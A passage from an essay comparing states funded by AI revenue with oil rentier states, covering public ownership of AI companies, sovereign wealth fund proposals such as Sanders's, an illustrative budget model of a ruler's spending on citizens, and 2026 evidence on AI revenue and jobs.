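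A government may have a data center on its territory and still depend on a foreign company that can cut off the service. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy with oil is imperfect. Oil companies wanted a resource that the country already had, whereas AI companies offer to supply one. Dealing with AI companies seems to leave the government with less to bargain with, although they still need land and electricity.

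### Owning AI companies

State ownership of AI companies would resemble state ownership of oil after the nationalizations. The government would no longer have to tax profits that companies can move abroad. But a seized oilfield still contains its oil, while an AI company may lose its best researchers, has to keep buying chips, and owns models that lose value as competitors improve theirs. The government could therefore end up with a company worth much less than it expected.

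The extra revenue might also be modest. In Nayebi's formula, raising public capture from 14.5 to 33 percent lowers the required productivity by 2.4. Raising capture from 33 to 100 percent, which would mean full public ownership, lowers the required productivity by only about another 1.6.

State ownership may be more politically dangerous with AI than with oil. A ruler who controls an oil company can use it to hand out jobs and hide payments, but he still has to pay police to watch his critics. A ruler who controls an AI company can use the product itself for surveillance and propaganda, even if the company makes no profit.

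### Public funds and dividends

Several politicians want the public to hold shares in AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund. In 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator, introduced a bill for a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in stock. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* reports that leading companies with at least 200 million dollars in annual revenue would hand over 50 percent of their shares. The fund would be worth about 7 trillion dollars and pay out 5 percent a year, or 350 billion dollars, which is slightly more than 1,000 dollars for each American.

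Sanders pointed to Alaska as a model, according to Futurism's *Bernie Sanders Announces Plan to Seize Half of AI Industry*. The payment under his plan would be about as large as Alaska's 2025 dividend and would cost roughly a tenth as much as the payment in Nayebi's calculation. Sanders's payment would help poor families but could not replace most people's wages.

Sanders's fund would own half of a single industry, mostly at home, so it would be more like Norway's stake in the oil company Equinor than like Norway's fund, which spreads its money over many industries abroad. If AI companies' share prices fell by half, so would the value of Sanders's fund. Companies that make no profit can't pay dividends for long, so the fund might have to sell shares to make its yearly payments. The public would have a financial interest in the companies' success, even when that success put people out of work.

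A commission of seven members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the fund. They could use the fund's votes to block company decisions they thought harmful. The bill's effect on the president's power would therefore depend on how easily he could replace them. Chad's oil committee was weak because its members could be replaced easily. According to Futurism, the bill has little chance of passing.

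In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British member of parliament Liam Byrne (2026) also called for a national fund that would help build AI infrastructure and share the wealth from it. President Donald Trump's government has bought a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and commentators have discussed whether he should create an AI fund as well. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. If so, a fund could leave the public with the companies' risks as well as a share of their gains.

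Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that technology companies are very different from the industries that pay for funds like Norway's. This is a good argument against holding only AI shares, but it does not rule out a public fund. A government could tax AI companies in cash and invest the money in many industries, as Norway does with its oil taxes. This would reduce both its gains if AI companies did extremely well and its losses if they failed.

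### Point by point

The table compares a typical oil-funded state since the 1970s with an AI-funded state. Much of the last column is conjecture, because no such state exists.

| Question | Oil-funded state | AI-funded state |
|---|---|---|
| Who captures the rent? | Mostly the government | Private companies at present, mostly in a few countries |
| Who are the buyers? | Mostly foreigners | Both domestic and foreign customers |
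| Does human labor lose value? | Oil does not do other people's jobs | AI could do many of them |
| Does coercion need people? | Yes, though some can be foreigners | Yes for now, but perhaps far fewer later |
| Who can halt the revenue? | Oil workers, and whoever controls pipelines and sea routes | Technical staff, and suppliers of chips, electricity and cloud services |
| How does the price move? | Large swings in both directions | Competition may push prices down for good, and share prices can crash |
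| Which institutions came first? | Often an autocracy or a new state | Long-standing democracies in some countries, autocracies in others |
| Do other states still need labor? | Yes | Perhaps not, if AI spreads everywhere |

Domestic buyers could restrain an AI-funded government. Beblawi's definition of a rentier state counted only rent from abroad, because domestic buyers need a productive economy to pay rent. According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the US economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to labor. If AI destroyed most wages, many of the businesses that pay for AI would lose their customers. A government that lived on taxes from AI would then have a reason to make sure people had money to spend. But Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems and the companies that run them could increasingly trade with each other,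 making household spending less important.

The people who could cut off the state's revenue would also be different. Striking oil workers helped remove the shah of Iran by cutting off most of his income. Engineers at AI companies and data centers might have similar power for a while. They would probably be fewer, better paid and less connected to the rest of society than oil workers, and they would lose their leverage if AI systems could be maintained without them. Foreign suppliers may keep their leverage for longer. A government that depends on imported chips has to consider the interests of the countries that make them, but those countries don't have to care how it treats its citizens.

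Oil prices usually recover from a crash, whereas income from AI could disappear for good if cheaper models arrived. Something similar happened in Chile. Centeno reports that nitrates and iodine provided half of its government revenue in 1900, but chemists later learned to make nitrates from nitrogen in the air, and most of that income vanished. A government that had abolished its other taxes while it had AI income would have to reintroduce them, perhaps for people who no longer earned much.

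Oil states have also existed in a world where most countries needed workers. Their citizens could look for jobs abroad, and they could see richer countries whose governments answered to voters. Some of those countries could pressure the rulers of oil states, as the United States pressured Kuwait's in 1991. If AI made labor less valuable everywhere at about the same time, emigration would be less of an escape. Governments that no longer depended on their own citizens might also be less inclined to defend the rights of people in other countries.

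### The ruler's budget with AI

The model of a ruler's budget shows why the loss of labor's value matters so much. In the original version, citizens produced 100√g when the ruler spent g on them. He took a fifth of this in tax, and spending 100 left him with the most money, whether or not he also had oil income of 500.

Suppose the 500 comes from AI instead, and that AI halves what citizens can produce, to 50√g. An extra unit of spending now raises output by 25/√g and the ruler's tax revenue by a fifth of that, 5/√g. He stops spending when this equals 1, at g = 25. The citizens' output falls from 1,000 to 250. It would have fallen only to 500 if he had kept spending 100, but his spending cut halves it again.

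The table adds a more extreme case, in which AI cuts what people can produce by 90 percent, and a favorable one, in which it makes them 50 percent more productive. All the numbers are invented, as before.

| | AI helps workers, 150√g | Oil, 100√g | AI replaces some labor, 50√g | AI replaces most labor, 10√g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income from oil or AI | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Best spending on citizens | 225 | 100 | 25 | 1 |
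| Citizens' output | 2,250 | 1,000 | 250 | 10 |
| Left to citizens after tax | 1,800 | 800 | 200 | 8 |
| What the ruler keeps | 725 | 600 | 525 | 501 |
| Share he loses in a tax refusal | 31% | 17% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Fiscal reliance on oil or AI | 53% | 71% | 91% | 99.6% |

The ruler's optimal spending on his citizens is proportional to the square of their productivity, so if they can produce a tenth as much, he spends a hundredth as much on them. AI that replaces labor could be worse than oil in this respect, because it gives him reason to neglect his citizens even if he leaves the tax rate alone. With oil, he neglected them only if he first chose to stop taxing them.

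The ruler may also want AI when his citizens would be better off without it. Without oil or AI, he keeps 100 and his citizens have 800 left after tax. If AI halves their productivity, he keeps 25 plus his revenue from AI, so he gains if that revenue exceeds 75. His citizens lose 600. He could compensate them in full if his revenue from AI were large enough, but nothing in the model makes him do so.

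In the favorable case, where AI raises people's productivity by half, the ruler more than doubles his spending on them, and a tax refusal costs him nearly a third of what he keeps. His income from AI is the same in all three AI cases, so the danger in the model comes much more from AI's effect on people's productivity than from the revenue itself. This supports Drago and Laine's preference for AI that helps workers, although companies will often profit more from AI that replaces them.

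### Reasons it could be milder than oil

Some of the countries with the strongest AI companies are old democracies, where voters can decide how to tax and regulate AI while their work is still valuable. Few oil states had this chance, but Norway did, and it kept both its elections and its taxes. China also has strong AI companies, but its citizens have no such vote.

Competition could also prevent AI from making governments independent of their citizens. If many companies offer similar models, most of the benefit will go to customers through lower prices, leaving little rent for a state to collect. But there will also be less money for dividends. Nayebi finds that a concentrated AI industry makes a large public payment easier to fund, because the companies earn higher profits that a government can tax. A country may therefore have to choose between a competitive industry that keeps its government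 dependent on ordinary taxes and a concentrated one that can fund dividends but could also free the government from depending on its citizens.

Generosity might cost an AI-funded ruler very little. In the case where AI halves people's productivity, he keeps the most, 525, by spending 25 on them. If he spent 100, he would keep 500, giving up less than 5 percent of his income to double their output. If AI also made food, medicine and housing cheaper, he could support them for even less. A ruler who even slightly cared about his people or feared them might well spend the larger amount. The Gulf monarchies show that such arrangements can last for decades, but the citizens depend on a choice the ruler is free to change.

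Taking away what people already have is also harder than never providing it. Most oil-funded autocrats began with poor populations who had few political rights. A government in a rich democracy would have to withdraw schools, pensions and votes from people who were used to them and could still organize. Kuwait's emir closed a parliament that was six decades old but kept paying salaries, and stopping those too would probably have been much riskier.

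### AI revenue and jobs in 2026

No government is close to funding itself from AI. Citing unnamed sources, Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was earning revenue at a rate of almost $70 billion a year. OpenAI has not confirmed the figure. Even if it is right, it is less than the Norwegian government expected to earn from oil and gas in 2026, in a country of 5.6 million people. The US federal government collects more than $5 trillion a year, so all of OpenAI's revenue would equal less than 1.5 percent of that. The government can tax only OpenAI's profits, which are reduced by its heavy spending on computing.

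Petroleum provides about 29 percent of Norway's state revenue, and Norway still depends on its taxpayers. To get the same share of 5 trillion dollars in revenue from AI, the US government would need to collect 1.45 trillion dollars a year from it. By a rough calculation, if the government captured one-third of AI profits, those profits would have to reach about 4.4 trillion dollars a year, more than 60 times OpenAI's reported revenue.

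The employment evidence also suggests that most people's labor has kept its value so far. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found no broad loss of jobs in the United States. But employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. This gap fits Drago and Laine's prediction that companies would cut junior jobs first, though other causes, such as a general slowdown in hiring, may explain part of it. The evidence does not show whether companies will cut more senior jobs later.

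Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies of every kind provided 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If that share rose toward Norwegian or Saudi levels while income taxes shrank, that would be a sign that governments were coming to depend on AI. The change could be quick once it began, as Nigeria's shift to oil revenue was in the 1960s.
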